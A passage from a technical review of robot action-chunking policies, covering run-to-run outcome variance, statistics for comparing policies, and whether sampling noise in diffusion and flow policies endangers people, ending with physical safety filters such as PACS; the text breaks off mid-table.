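In the table, PAINT and RTC differ on only one task, by two successes out of 20, which is too little to favor either. They are harder to compare with ensembling, because the robot stopped between chunks under ensembling but kept moving under PAINT and RTC. PAINT matched the committed actions more closely than RTC in all six cases, with average mismatches of 0.023 to 0.034, compared with 0.025 to 0.036 for RTC.

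PAINT doesn't backpropagate through the network, but it isn't always faster than RTC. It took 86 milliseconds per chunk on GR00T, compared with RTC's 113, and 311 milliseconds on π0, compared with 213. Reusing the previous chunk's noise, shifted by the delay, would take much less computation, but in simulation it left a larger mismatch and was less robust to delay.

### Training for the join, and starting without noise

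Several methods from 2026 change the policy so that it needs less correction at run time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that smooth joins between chunks are not enough, because the actions executed during the delay also come from an older observation. Their method, REMAC, trains the policy with simulated delays and excludes the first d actions of each chunk from the training goal, so the policy learns to predict only the actions the robot will still execute. At run time, the flow starts from the old chunk's leftover actions, followed by zeros, instead of from Gaussian noise.

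*STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a prediction instead of pure noise. A small network predicts the next chunk from the previous one and the current observation, and a diffusion policy refines it in as few as two steps. The method normally adds no noise to the starting prediction. If successive chunks barely differ, which suggests that the arm is stuck, it adds some to get the arm moving again.

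*DiscreteRTC* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that represents a chunk as tokens and learns to fill in hidden ones. Such a policy can keep the committed tokens and fill in the rest without a separate correction. The paper reports that this takes about 0.7 times the computation of generating a whole chunk, compared with 1.7 times for RTC on a flow policy. It reports a 65% higher success rate than RTC on a task where a robot defends a goal against a fast hockey puck, although the two policies also represent actions differently.

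Other designs change when the policy computes actions. *RAVEL* (2026) continuously refines the actions waiting to be executed, so the robot no longer jumps from one finished chunk to the next. *React When You Need To* (2026) triggers a new chunk when the scene changes instead of at a fixed rate.

### Why two runs can still differ

All of these methods compare a new chunk with the previous chunk of the same run. If the first draw sends the arm left, a well-joined second chunk continues left. On the next run, the first draw may send the arm right, and the same method will keep it moving right just as reliably.

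Joining chunks can make separate runs differ more. Suppose each chunk moves the arm 4 cm left or right with equal probability, regardless of where the arm is. If the policy draws a direction independently for each of five chunks, the movements partly cancel, and the final position has a standard deviation of 4 × √5, or about 9 cm. If it draws a direction for the first chunk and repeats it for the other four, the arm always ends 20 cm to one side, and the standard deviation is 20 cm. The runs are smoother but differ more than twice as much. A longer execution horizon has the same effect, because it also makes one draw last longer.

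The first random draw can keep influencing the movement even when later chunks start without noise. STEP, for example, draws Gaussian noise only for the first chunk of a run, then uses each chunk to predict the next.

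## How much outcomes vary from run to run

How often outcomes differ between runs depends on p, the probability that a given trained policy succeeds from a given starting arrangement of the robot and objects. Every run from that start ends the same way if p is 0 or 1, while each run is equally likely to succeed or fail if p is 0.5.

A success rate is an average over many starts, so it doesn't show how p, the probability of success from a given start, varies between them. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time over 50 starts might have p = 0.9 at every start, or p = 1 at 45 starts and p = 0 at the other 5. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one run per start.

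Repeating the same 50 starts can show whether a policy with a 90% success rate succeeds 90% of the time from every start, or always succeeds from 45 starts and always fails from 5. In the first case, the overall success rate varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. In the second, it doesn't vary. Even two runs per start show the difference: about 9 of the 50 starts would give one success and one failure in the first case, and none would in the second.

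Most real policies fall somewhere between these extremes. With p̄ for the average of p over all starts, the variance of a single outcome splits into two parts:

**p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p**

The first part is the variation that remains when the start stays the same, and the second comes from differences between starts. The first part divided by the total can be called the rerun share. It is 100% if p is the same for every start and 0% if each start gives the same outcome every time it is rerun.

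### What can change between runs

The policy's own random draws, or action noise, are only one reason p can lie between 0 and 1. On a physical robot, the light changes, the cameras add noise, the joints wear, and nobody can put a block back in exactly the same place. A simulator can restore the starting state exactly, but its graphics or physics calculations may still differ between runs.

The training seed is a separate source of variation because it sets the random choices made during training. A new training seed produces a different network, with its own p at every start. Runs of a single checkpoint don't show this variation, but it matters when comparing training methods.

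Isolating the effect of action noise requires redrawing the noise while keeping everything else fixed. Running a deterministic policy in the same setup is a good check, because any differences between its runs must come from something else. Many evaluations don't separate action noise from other sources of variation. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), for example, tests policies with three seeds on a fixed set of starts, but its seeds vary the simulator and the policy's sampling together.

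### Repeated runs in simulation

*Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test. It compares four VLAs on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT make no random draws, UniVLA samples discrete codes at a temperature of 0.75, and π0.5 uses flow matching. Each policy ran five times from each of 60 configurations (ten tasks, three starting layouts and two wordings of the instruction), for 1,200 runs.

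The two policies without random draws reproduced their paths byte for byte, so the simulator added no variation in those runs. The differences between runs of the other two policies therefore almost certainly came from sampling.

Lin and colleagues measured these differences with dynamic time warping, which matches points along two paths even if one arm moves faster. They added up the gaps between matched points and divided by the total number of points in both paths. The median distance between successful runs was 5.3 mm for UniVLA and 6.7 mm for π0.5. Starting π0.5 from another layout of the same task gave a median of 14.1 mm, about twice the effect of redrawing the noise. Because the divisor counts the points in both paths, the average gap between matched points can be up to twice the reported distance, or about 13 mm for π0.5 when only the noise is redrawn.

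The outcomes can be calculated from the number of pairs in which both runs succeeded. Five successful runs form ten pairs, so 60 configurations give at most 600. The two policies without random draws had 480 and 380 such pairs, so one succeeded every time from 48 configurations and the other from 38, and both failed every time from the rest. π0.5 had 588, which means it failed in 3 of 300 runs, each from a configuration where the other four runs succeeded. UniVLA had 596, so it failed once. The sampling policies' few failures came from unlucky draws, not from configurations they couldn't handle.

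Results on a harder task were similar, but with many more failures. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) ran a flow policy eight times from each of 100 starts on Tool-Hang, the insertion task described earlier. The policy succeeded in 76.25% of single runs. The chance of at least one success rose to 93.68% with two runs and 100% with eight. If the chance of success were 76.25% at every start, the two-run figure would be 94.36%, so the starts must have been almost equally hard.

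The same paper tested a policy that predicts actions directly. Without noise, the policy succeeded from 81% of the starts, and in a repeatable simulator it would fail from the other 19% every time. Adding a little noise to its predictions lowered the single-run success rate only to about 79%, but the policy then succeeded from every start at least once in eight runs. With noise, it could fail from any start instead of always failing from the same ones. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) likewise found large gains for Diffusion Policy from counting the best of up to five runs instead of averaging them.

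GR00T N1.5 behaved differently on a task that moves an object from a kitchen cabinet to the counter. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fixed five scenes and let the action noise vary. They ran each scene 10 to 100 times and repeated the whole experiment ten times, using one checkpoint from training epoch 20 and another from epoch 80. The table shows success rates in percent. The "equal p" columns give the standard deviation expected if all five scenes were equally hard.

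| Rollouts per repetition | Epoch 20: mean | Measured SD | SD with equal p | Epoch 80: mean | Measured SD | SD with equal p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.2 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 38.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 20.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 250 | 39.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 38.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 21.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The epoch-80 checkpoint scored from 12% to 28% in identical experiments of 50 rollouts each. Yang and colleagues warn that many published improvements are smaller than this 16-percentage-point spread.

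The measured variation from run to run is smaller than it would be if all the scenes were equally hard, especially at epoch 20. The epoch-20 figures are close to what would result if the policy almost always succeeded in two scenes and almost always failed in three. In that case, most outcomes would depend on the scene rather than the sampled noise. The epoch-80 checkpoint performed worse overall, and its outcomes depended more on the noise.

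In Yang and colleagues' data, the randomness shrinks with more trials roughly as ordinary sampling error should, although they say more trials can't fully remove it. The main obstacle is the number of rollouts needed, since 100 trials per scene would take 4,000 across the benchmark's eight tasks. Their design isolates action noise if the simulator always gives the same result for the same actions. They fixed the simulator's seeds, but testing a policy without random draws would have been a useful check of this.

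World-action models draw noise for their video frames as well as their actions. *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026) varied the video noise of one such model and kept the action noise matched, so its results do not measure the effect of action noise. The model ran eight times in each of 30 situations, chosen because its samples there seemed to split into several modes. Every run succeeded in 25 situations, every run failed in one, and outcomes were mixed in four. In a larger test of 500 episodes per setting, changing how the model drew its video noise changed the overall success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, which chance could explain. The outcome of an individual episode can therefore vary from run to run while the average success rate barely changes.

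### When a rerun doesn't match

Results can vary even with identical starts and seeds if the simulator doesn't repeat exactly. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the published checkpoints and seeds to re-run the winning entry of a 2025 contest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household chores. The score for each task was the share of its sub-goals that the robot completed, averaged over ten trials with different layouts. Their scores differed from the posted ones by more than 27% on three of the 50 tasks: storing food, assembling gift baskets and sorting household items.

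They suggest that the simulator slightly changes lighting, shadows or object appearance between runs, and that the policy is sensitive to such changes. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and they also ran the policy on their own machines.

The simulator's direct effect may have been tiny, because the control loop can amplify a small difference until two runs with the same noise have little in common. An average over ten trials is then very imprecise. If a task has a true success rate of about 25% and each trial either succeeds or fails completely, the difference between two independent ten-trial averages has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so gaps of 27 points on a few of 50 tasks would be unsurprising.

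### A physical arm tested twice

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested four kinds of policy on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Each block of tests used the same ten ball placements.

Twelve pairs of 10-trial blocks used the same checkpoint for both blocks, five with π0.5 and seven with Diffusion Policy. Three of the pairs come from one checkpoint that had three blocks. The number of successes differed by an average of 2.0 out of 10 between paired blocks. The outcome changed at 40 of the 120 placements, compared with 44 expected if placement made no difference, a gap that chance could easily explain.

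The placements seemed to matter a little. Excluding two pairs with no successes, the next attempt at the same placement succeeded in 39 of 56 cases after a success and in 23 of 44 after a failure. Across all its tests, the working version of π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts from one placement and 6 of 20 from another.

Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable. One checkpoint scored 7 out of 10, then 2 out of 10 six days later. The variance between its repeated blocks was 2.2 times what independent draws would produce, compared with 1.4 times for π0.5. The excess could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it must come from conditions that changed between blocks, because fresh action noise alone can't produce more variance than independent draws at a given success rate.

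This experiment doesn't isolate action noise, because the light varied, an operator placed the balls by hand, and the hardware could change over the 17 days of testing. Scoring added a little more uncertainty, since Cowling corrected 27 of 1,340 results after checking the recordings. Re-testing ACT, which makes no random draws at run time, would have shown how much the rest of the setup contributed to the variation, but the study re-tested only π0.5 and Diffusion Policy.

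The rerun share puts these experiments on a common scale. The figures below are estimates based on the published counts and standard deviations.

| Policy and task | What could change between runs | Average success | Rerun share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | Nothing detectable | 63% and 80% (order not specified) | 0% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | Action noise | 99% | About 100%, based on three failures |
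| Flow policy, Tool-Hang | Action noise | 76% | 96% |
| GR00T N1.5 at epoch 20, cabinet to counter | Action noise | 38% | About 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 at epoch 80, cabinet to counter | Action noise | 21% | 30–70% |
| π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, physical arm, pairs with any success | Action noise, light, placement and hardware | 59% | About 90% |

Policies that sample their actions differ in how much of their unreliability comes from sampling. Even two checkpoints of one model differ on the same task, although the GR00T figures come from only five scenes. A policy can have a high rerun share and still rarely fail. π0.5's failures on LIBERO-Spatial seem to come entirely from sampling, but it failed only three times in 300 runs.

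### Variation between training runs

Retraining a model can change its score as much as re-testing it does. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two models with five seeds each and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to LIBERO. The first model scored 77.2% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the second had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The paper puts evaluation noise at about 1 point, so some of this spread probably comes from testing. The first model beat the second with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, which is stronger evidence for its small advantage than a single comparison would be.

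The effect can be much larger on a physical robot. Cowling trained SmolVLA with four seeds on the same 200 demonstrations, and the models scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10. They differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all, since it never started in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the ten episodes. The demonstrations began with a median of 2.8 seconds without movement, and some of the models apparently learned to keep still.

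The robot's starting position can affect how much success varies between training seeds. In *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026), success on LIBERO-10 varied widely between seeds when the gripper began in the benchmark's official state, which differs from how the demonstrations start. When the gripper began open, which is closer to the demonstrations, every seed of the paper's new method did well. Probably only some of the networks had learned to recover from the unfamiliar start.

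*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) writes the two sources as

**p(success | dataset) = ∫ p_eval(success | w) · p_train(w | dataset) dw**

where w is the network's weights. The first factor is how often one trained network succeeds, and the second is how likely training is to produce that network. The study ran 50 physical rollouts per task for each policy and condition, but its confidence intervals cover only the first factor. They show how well a particular network did, and leave open whether the same method would do as well if someone trained it again.

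### Comparing two policies

A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a standard error of 5.7 points over 50 independent rollouts. The measured success rates of two such policies would need to differ by about 16 points before the difference was clearly more than chance. Reliably telling an 85% policy from a 90% one takes roughly 690 rollouts of each. Cowling found that, with blocks of ten rollouts, two policies must differ by about six successes to be clearly different.

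Testing both policies from the same starts can help, and McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores starts where both policies succeed or both fail and asks whether the remaining ones favour one policy by more than a fair coin would. Yang and colleagues compared GR00T with a modified version in 75 paired trials of the cabinet task. GR00T succeeded in 32 and the modified version in 24. The reported p-value of 0.186 implies that GR00T alone succeeded in 18 trials and the modified version alone in 10. A lead of almost 11 points was therefore weak evidence of a real difference. (For this comparison they fixed the action noise, which makes the scores repeatable but ties them to one set of draws.)

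Pairing, or testing two policies from the same starts, helps less when more of the variation in outcomes comes from rerunning the same start. If the start fully determines each policy's outcome, repeating the comparison from those starts gives the same result every time. If each policy has a 0.9 chance of success at every start and runs once from each of 50 starts, the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, with or without pairing.

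Repeating runs from the same start helps separate the sources of variation, but it is a poor way to estimate an average success rate. Suppose a tester has time for 50 rollouts of a policy that always succeeds from 90% of starts and always fails from the rest. Running 50 random starts once each gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Running 10 random starts five times each gives 9.5 points, because the repeats add no information. If the policy instead had a 90% chance of success from every start, both plans would give 4.2 points.

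Noise does most damage to small differences between measured rates. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, wanted to know whether a policy that copes with disturbances one at a time also copes with all of them together. They tested 400 configurations in LIBERO under six disturbances, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. Each policy ran once under each disturbance and once under all six combined. They then counted two kinds of change:

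- An emergent failure is a configuration where all six separate runs succeed but the combined run fails.
- A compensated success is one where at least one separate run fails but the combined run succeeds.

For π0.5 at medium severity, there were 81 emergent failures and 53 compensated successes, a difference of −7.0 percentage points (95% interval −13.5 to −0.5). When all the perturbed runs were repeated with a new seed but the same starts and assigned disturbances, the counts became 74 and 62, and the estimated difference shrank to −3.0 points. A SmolVLA effect of +5.5 points also stopped being statistically significant. The rates of emergent failure and compensated success each moved by at most 2.75 points in any repeated test, but shifts in opposite directions add up when one rate is subtracted from the other.

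Chance alone can produce stable rates, so the stable rates don't quite support Sawada and Kasahara's inference that policy randomness doesn't explain the changes in outcome. If a policy succeeded 90% of the time under every condition from every start, all six separate runs would succeed in 53% of configurations. The combined run would fail in a tenth of those, giving about 5% emergent failures. In the other 47%, the combined run would usually succeed, giving about 42% compensated successes. A new seed would give nearly the same percentages, but for different configurations.

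OpenVLA-OFT provides better evidence because it draws no action noise. Its outcome still changed in 27.25% of configurations at medium severity, so action noise can't be the only cause. Some of the disturbances, such as pixel noise and actuator noise, are also random, and a new seed may redraw them too. Running each condition twice and checking whether the same configurations fail would show how many of the changes come from the disturbances and how many from the policy's random draw of action noise.

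## Whether the variation is a safety problem in itself

Most of the failures counted so far were harmless, such as a bowl dropped in a simulator or a green ball left on a table. To judge whether run-to-run variation endangers anyone, it helps to separate repeatability, predictability and safety. A robot is repeatable if it makes the same motion whenever it starts from the same situation. It is predictable if a person can tell roughly what it will do from what they can see and already know. It is safe if the chance of harm, weighted by the severity of the harm, is acceptably low where it works.

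A robot can be repeatable, predictable or safe without being the other two. For example, a heavy, fast arm might have a policy that makes no random draws but switches route when the light changes slightly. It is repeatable, since replaying the recorded images produces exactly the same actions, but a bystander can't predict which way it will swing, and a hit could break bones. An arm that throws metal castings across an unfenced aisle every ten seconds, with 20 cm of scatter, is predictable because everyone knows roughly what it will do, but it is neither repeatable nor safe. A foam-covered toy arm that twitches at random, too weakly to hurt anyone, is safe but neither repeatable nor predictable.

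### The argument against random actions

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) list sampling variance as an open problem in their survey, *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*. As examples, they warn that small variations in a sampled trajectory can cause unstable grasps or collisions, and say that an assembly robot should repeat a motion plan almost identically. They give no figures for how often these failures occur. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) write in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that because diffusion policies are stochastic and end-to-end, they are particularly prone to unsafe and erratic behaviour, especially in unfamiliar situations.

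Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *DDAT*, call the randomness of diffusion "fundamentally at odds" with the exact equations of robot motion, but their specific concern is that a diffusion planner can output a sequence of positions that the robot physically cannot follow. A planner with no random input would have the same problem if its predictions were slightly wrong, and the sampler in *DDAT* is deterministic once it has its starting noise.

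Written out in steps, the general argument goes like this:

1. The same observation can lead to different actions.
2. A passed test therefore doesn't settle what will happen on the next run.
3. People nearby, and the engineers, therefore can't rely on what they have seen the robot do.
4. The randomness is therefore a hazard in itself.

The opening claim is true of most generative policies, even those with a deterministic flow sampler, as *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) notes about its own evaluations. The conclusions drawn from that claim are much less certain.

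### What a passed test shows

Suppose each run of a sampling policy has a 0.001 chance of injuring someone, whatever the starting state. The chance of at least one injury in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose a second policy makes no random draws, but injures someone every time it starts from one of a particular 0.1% of states, and never otherwise. If every run begins from a fresh, randomly chosen state, the chance over 1,000 runs is again 63%, so injury counts alone would not distinguish the two policies.

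Let h(o, z) be the harm in a run that starts from state o and draws random numbers z. The expected harm is the average of h over both. If an engineer picks one z at random and reuses it in every run, the expected harm before the choice is still that average, though the chosen z may turn out better or worse (some fixed noise vectors fail almost every time). So varying the noise between runs doesn't in itself raise expected harm. A policy that samples can be more dangerous than one that doesn't, but only if its samples are more harmful on average.

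Testing runs into the same arithmetic. If n independent trials all pass, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per run is

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

which is close to 3/n for large n. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.001 would get through the test without an incident.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on harm per run | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.001 |
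|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

One passed test gives very little evidence about the next run. However, 300 trials without a failure, each from a fresh starting state, leave the same 1% bound on the failure rate for a regression policy as for a sampling policy. The difficulty in both cases is running enough trials, and 300 is already more than most of the robot studies described above could run on hardware.

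Random sampling matters when a robot repeatedly starts from the same state, as when an arm picks identical parts from the same fixture all day. If the policy makes no random draws and the observations repeat exactly, a single test run shows whether the arm will collide, and nobody needs to be nearby during that test. If the policy samples its actions and has a 0.001 chance of collision per run, it would take about 1,000 runs on average to see a collision.

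The argument is strongest in this case, but few of the jobs people train these policies for are like it. A robot that always faces the same fixture can usually follow a programmed path. In a kitchen or even on a lab bench, no two camera images are identical, and in Pan and colleagues' tests, regression policies were at least as sensitive to small differences in the observation as flow policies. Testing a deterministic policy on one image therefore shows only what the policy does for that image, and the next image will be different.

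Removing the noise also makes failures cluster. If 1,000 robots run the same sampling policy in identical cells, a 0.001 chance of harm per run means about one incident each time all the robots run once. If the policy has no random draws and the cells are truly identical, either all the robots cause harm or none do. The expected number of incidents can be the same in both cases, but a failure shared by every robot is easier to find in a test and much worse if nobody finds it.

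### Unsafe runs without any noise

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how safe policies are in practice, with and without random draws. It takes simulated tasks from existing benchmarks and checks every run against a set of limits. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the arm or its load presses on furniture with more than 200 newtons, an object that isn't part of the task moves by more than 5 mm, or a held object tilts by more than 15° in transport. Each task uses only the limits that make sense for it, so a bottle going into a wine rack may tilt. The scenes contain no people, and the simulator's contact forces are approximate.

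The table shows some of the 18 policies that they ran on LIBERO, with 800 runs each.

| Policy | Type | Success (%) | Runs within all limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No random draws | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No random draws | 97.8 | 80.1 |
| SmolVLA | Flow matching | 73.2 | 72.9 |
| π0 | Flow matching | 93.9 | 77.5 |
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 96.6 | 77.6 |
| GR00T N1.6 | Flow matching | 97.1 | 78.4 |
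| GR00T N1.7 | Flow matching | 94.2 | 72.0 |

The table's entries for the OpenVLA models assume that the models ran as they did in Lin and colleagues' tests, where they reproduced their paths exactly. OpenVLA-OFT broke a limit in about a fifth of its runs with no action noise. π0.5 broke one in 22% of its runs, and chance could explain the difference between the two. GR00T N1.7 was clearly worse, but these policies also differ in size, training data and much else, so the table can't show how much of any gap comes from sampling.

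Some of the danger comes from the task. In a kitchen task that involves moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke at least one limit, so redrawing the noise never produced a successful run within the limits. Perhaps the task can't be done within them, or perhaps all the policies learned the same unsafe behavior.

### Whether smooth, deterministic policies are more reliable

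Removing the random draws from a policy does not guarantee that small errors stay small. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that there are problems where any smooth (never changing action abruptly), deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone can drift off course exponentially. This can happen even when small disturbances to the system die out by themselves and the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic. The policy's error over H steps can reach a constant times 1.05^H times the best error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

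They explain the idea with a one-dimensional example. Let x be the robot's distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose it evolves as

**x_{t+1} = ξ·ρ·x_t + u_t**

where u is the policy's correction, ρ is a known number above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The demonstrations never leave the path, so they don't reveal the sign. Close to the path, a smooth policy is roughly u = k·x for some number k. The error is then multiplied at each step by k + ρ or by k − ρ, depending on the sign. Whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of ρ or more, so in one of the two worlds the error grows.

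Unlike a smooth deterministic policy, a random policy can apply either +ρx or −ρx at each step with equal probability. Half the time this cancels the error completely, after which it stays at zero, and otherwise it multiplies the error by 2ρ.

The size of rare errors matters a lot for robot safety. With ρ = 1.1 and an initial error of 1 mm, a policy that never corrects anything (k = 0) is 2.6 mm off the path after ten steps. The coin-flipping policy is exactly on the path in 1,023 of 1,024 runs and 2.7 metres off in the remaining one. The average error is 2.6 mm for both. Simchowitz and colleagues count the coin-flipping as an improvement because they cap the penalty for an error, so a rare, enormous one adds little. But the policy that is always 2.6 mm off is probably safer for someone standing two metres away, because a 2.7-metre error could reach them.

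Policies can also avoid this problem without randomness. A policy that alternates between the two corrections has no error left after two steps, whichever sign is right, and never deviates by more than 2.2 mm in this example. A policy that has access to its last action can infer the sign. Adding the same random jitter in every state to a smooth policy doesn't help, because the exponential bound still applies.

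In simulations of a system built to be hard in this way, Diffusion Policy accumulated less error than squared-error regression, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. But this is a worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path, and Pan and colleagues found regression nearly as successful as flow on most benchmarks. The worst-case result is a good reason not to assume that removing the noise makes a robot safer, but it isn't evidence that sampling makes a robot safer either.

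### Counting unsafe runs from one start

The most useful measurement would be to hold one state fixed, redraw only the action noise, and count how often the robot collides with something or exceeds its limits. This would show how much of the danger depends on the random noise.

*Neural MP* (2024) sampled 100 trajectories from a learned motion planner for an arm working among real bins and checked each against a 3D scan of the scene. Only 25 were free of contact. Many of the others would just have grazed something, which the paper attributes to the imprecision of regression. The test covered one scene, and the planner may not behave like a diffusion or flow policy, but the result shows that whether an arm touches its surroundings can depend on which trajectory is drawn.

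Fan and colleagues used a policy closer to the ones at issue here. To collect training data, they ran π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial 1,600 times, eight times from each starting state. In 202 runs, the robot completed the task but broke a limit. For 170 of these, another run from the same starting state succeeded safely, so most of the unsafe successes could have been avoided without changing the starting state. The other 32 came from at least four starting states, none of which produced a safe success.

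In the evaluation before further training, the same policy succeeded in 99.5% of runs on these tasks, but only 85% of runs stayed within all the limits. The few failures that Lin and colleagues counted on these tasks therefore don't show how often the policy's safety varied.

Some starting states also seem to have been much riskier than others. Fan and colleagues formed 607 pairs of one safe and one unsafe success from the same start. If those are all the possible pairs, then for each of the 170 unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 of the other seven runs from the same start were safe successes. If every start had been equally risky, that average would be about 6. But both the simulator's random seed and the action noise changed between runs, so the data can't show how many of the differences came from the policy's random sampling.

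Training π0.5 on the pairs to prefer the safe version raised the share of runs within all limits from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training seeds. The policy still started from random noise, but it produced better samples.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) chooses a robot's next action by running a simulator repeatedly from the same state. After trying each candidate action, it runs four continuations to estimate the chance of finishing without any safety cost. Four continuations can only give estimates of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which may be enough to reject a terrible action but are too coarse to estimate a one-in-a-thousand risk.

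### Where the randomness does matter

The claim that people can't rely on what they have seen is partly right. A person who works beside an arm learns where it usually goes and stands somewhere else, but that doesn't keep them safe if the arm has a rare second route. A policy without random draws can also have one, for example if its route depends on a shadow. But people might eventually learn how the shadow affects the route, whereas they can't learn to predict a random draw.

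A bystander usually needs to know which space the arm might enter and how fast. A robot that passes left or right at random, but never leaves a marked area, is predictable enough for anyone who stays outside that area. The random sampling also finishes before the arm moves. Once π0 has computed a chunk of actions, the motion planned for the next second is available, so in principle a light or a projected line could show people which way the arm is about to go.

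Random sampling makes it harder to check whether a repair worked. Suppose an engineer retrains a policy after the arm hits a shelf. If the policy has no random draws, replaying the recorded observations shows whether it still gives the same bad command. If the policy samples randomly and the collision happened in only one run in a thousand from that state, the engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a collision to be reasonably confident that the new rate is lower. Replaying with the original noise is quicker, but it only tests the draws that caused the first collision.

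Reconstructing an incident depends mostly on keeping records. If nobody stored the noise, an investigator can't recompute the arm's movement. But the 1,600 random numbers in a π0 draw take up only 6.4 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. At two draws per second, that is about 46 megabytes an hour, far less than uncompressed camera video. Saving the action chunks takes the same space and shows what the robot was told to do. Saving the noise as well lets an investigator test what the robot would have done with another draw, which could help distinguish a rare sample from a policy that nearly always hits the shelf in that situation.

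Rare samples deserve the most attention because a robot draws so often. At two draws per second, it makes 57,600 draws in an eight-hour day. If one draw in a million produces a violent motion, the chance of at least one such motion in a day is 5.6%. A deterministic policy also has many chances to fail, since it computes each new chunk from a new image. But when the scene hardly changes, as when an arm waits for a person to hand it something, its chunks should hardly change either, while a sampling policy could still produce a rare motion on any draw. A few hundred test runs may not include any of these rare motions.

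Random sampling can make a robot harder to anticipate, test and investigate. But it isn't a hazard as safety engineers use the word, which is a potential source of harm, such as a moving mass, a sharp tool or a place where a hand can get trapped. The sampled action affects how likely the robot is to bring that source into contact with someone. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can limit an arm's speed, force and reach without knowing which action it will sample.

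### Limits that hold for every sample

The simplest protections act on the command sent to the motors, regardless of what produced it. If a controller caps the gripper's speed at 0.25 m/s, the gripper can't travel more than 12.5 cm in half a second, whatever action chunk the policy samples.

Keeping a minimum distance works in a similar way. Suppose a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The sensors need 0.1 seconds to detect the person, and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The person covers 64 cm in that time and the arm 25 cm. At these speeds, the controller must start to react when they are at least 89 cm apart, plus an allowance for sensor error, regardless of the policy.

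Steering a sample away from danger while the policy generates it offers less protection than checking the finished motion. Bouvier and colleagues note that soft constraints like this steering can't guarantee that every sample complies, which is why many systems generate a large batch and pick the sample closest to complying. A guarantee requires a check that can stop the finished motion.

Römer and colleagues built such a check for diffusion and flow policies, called PACS (path-consistent safety filtering). It never changes the arm's path. It only slows the arm down or stops it along the way. The filter works as follows:

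1. The policy samples a chunk, and the computer turns the actions it will execute into a smooth trajectory within the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk limits. This takes about 5 milliseconds.
2. Up to a thousand times per second, the filter considers a short stretch of that trajectory followed by an emergency stop along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy during this plan, and all the space that a person could reach in the same time, given limits on human speed and sensor error.
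4. If the plan meets the safety limit, the robot carries out the next small step. Otherwise it follows the last emergency stop that passed the check.

The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts in a safe state with a verified way to stop. At every step it either finds a new plan that also ends in a verified stop or keeps following the one it already has. The proof doesn't depend on where the action chunk came from, so it covers rare draws as well as typical ones.

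Römer and colleagues used two kinds of limit. Speed and separation monitoring allows no contact with a moving robot, so the arm must have stopped whenever the two regions could overlap. Power and force limiting allows contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy stays below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so if the moving parts act like a mass of 2 kg, the top speeds are about 51, 12 and 3 cm/s.

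They tested the filter on a Franka arm with two policies, a diffusion policy and SmolVLA. Both drew new starting noise about every 0.2 seconds. The robot had three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reached into the same area, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The figures are percentages from 30 runs per row and setting.

| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter | Time in violation, PACS |
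|---|---|---|---|---|---|
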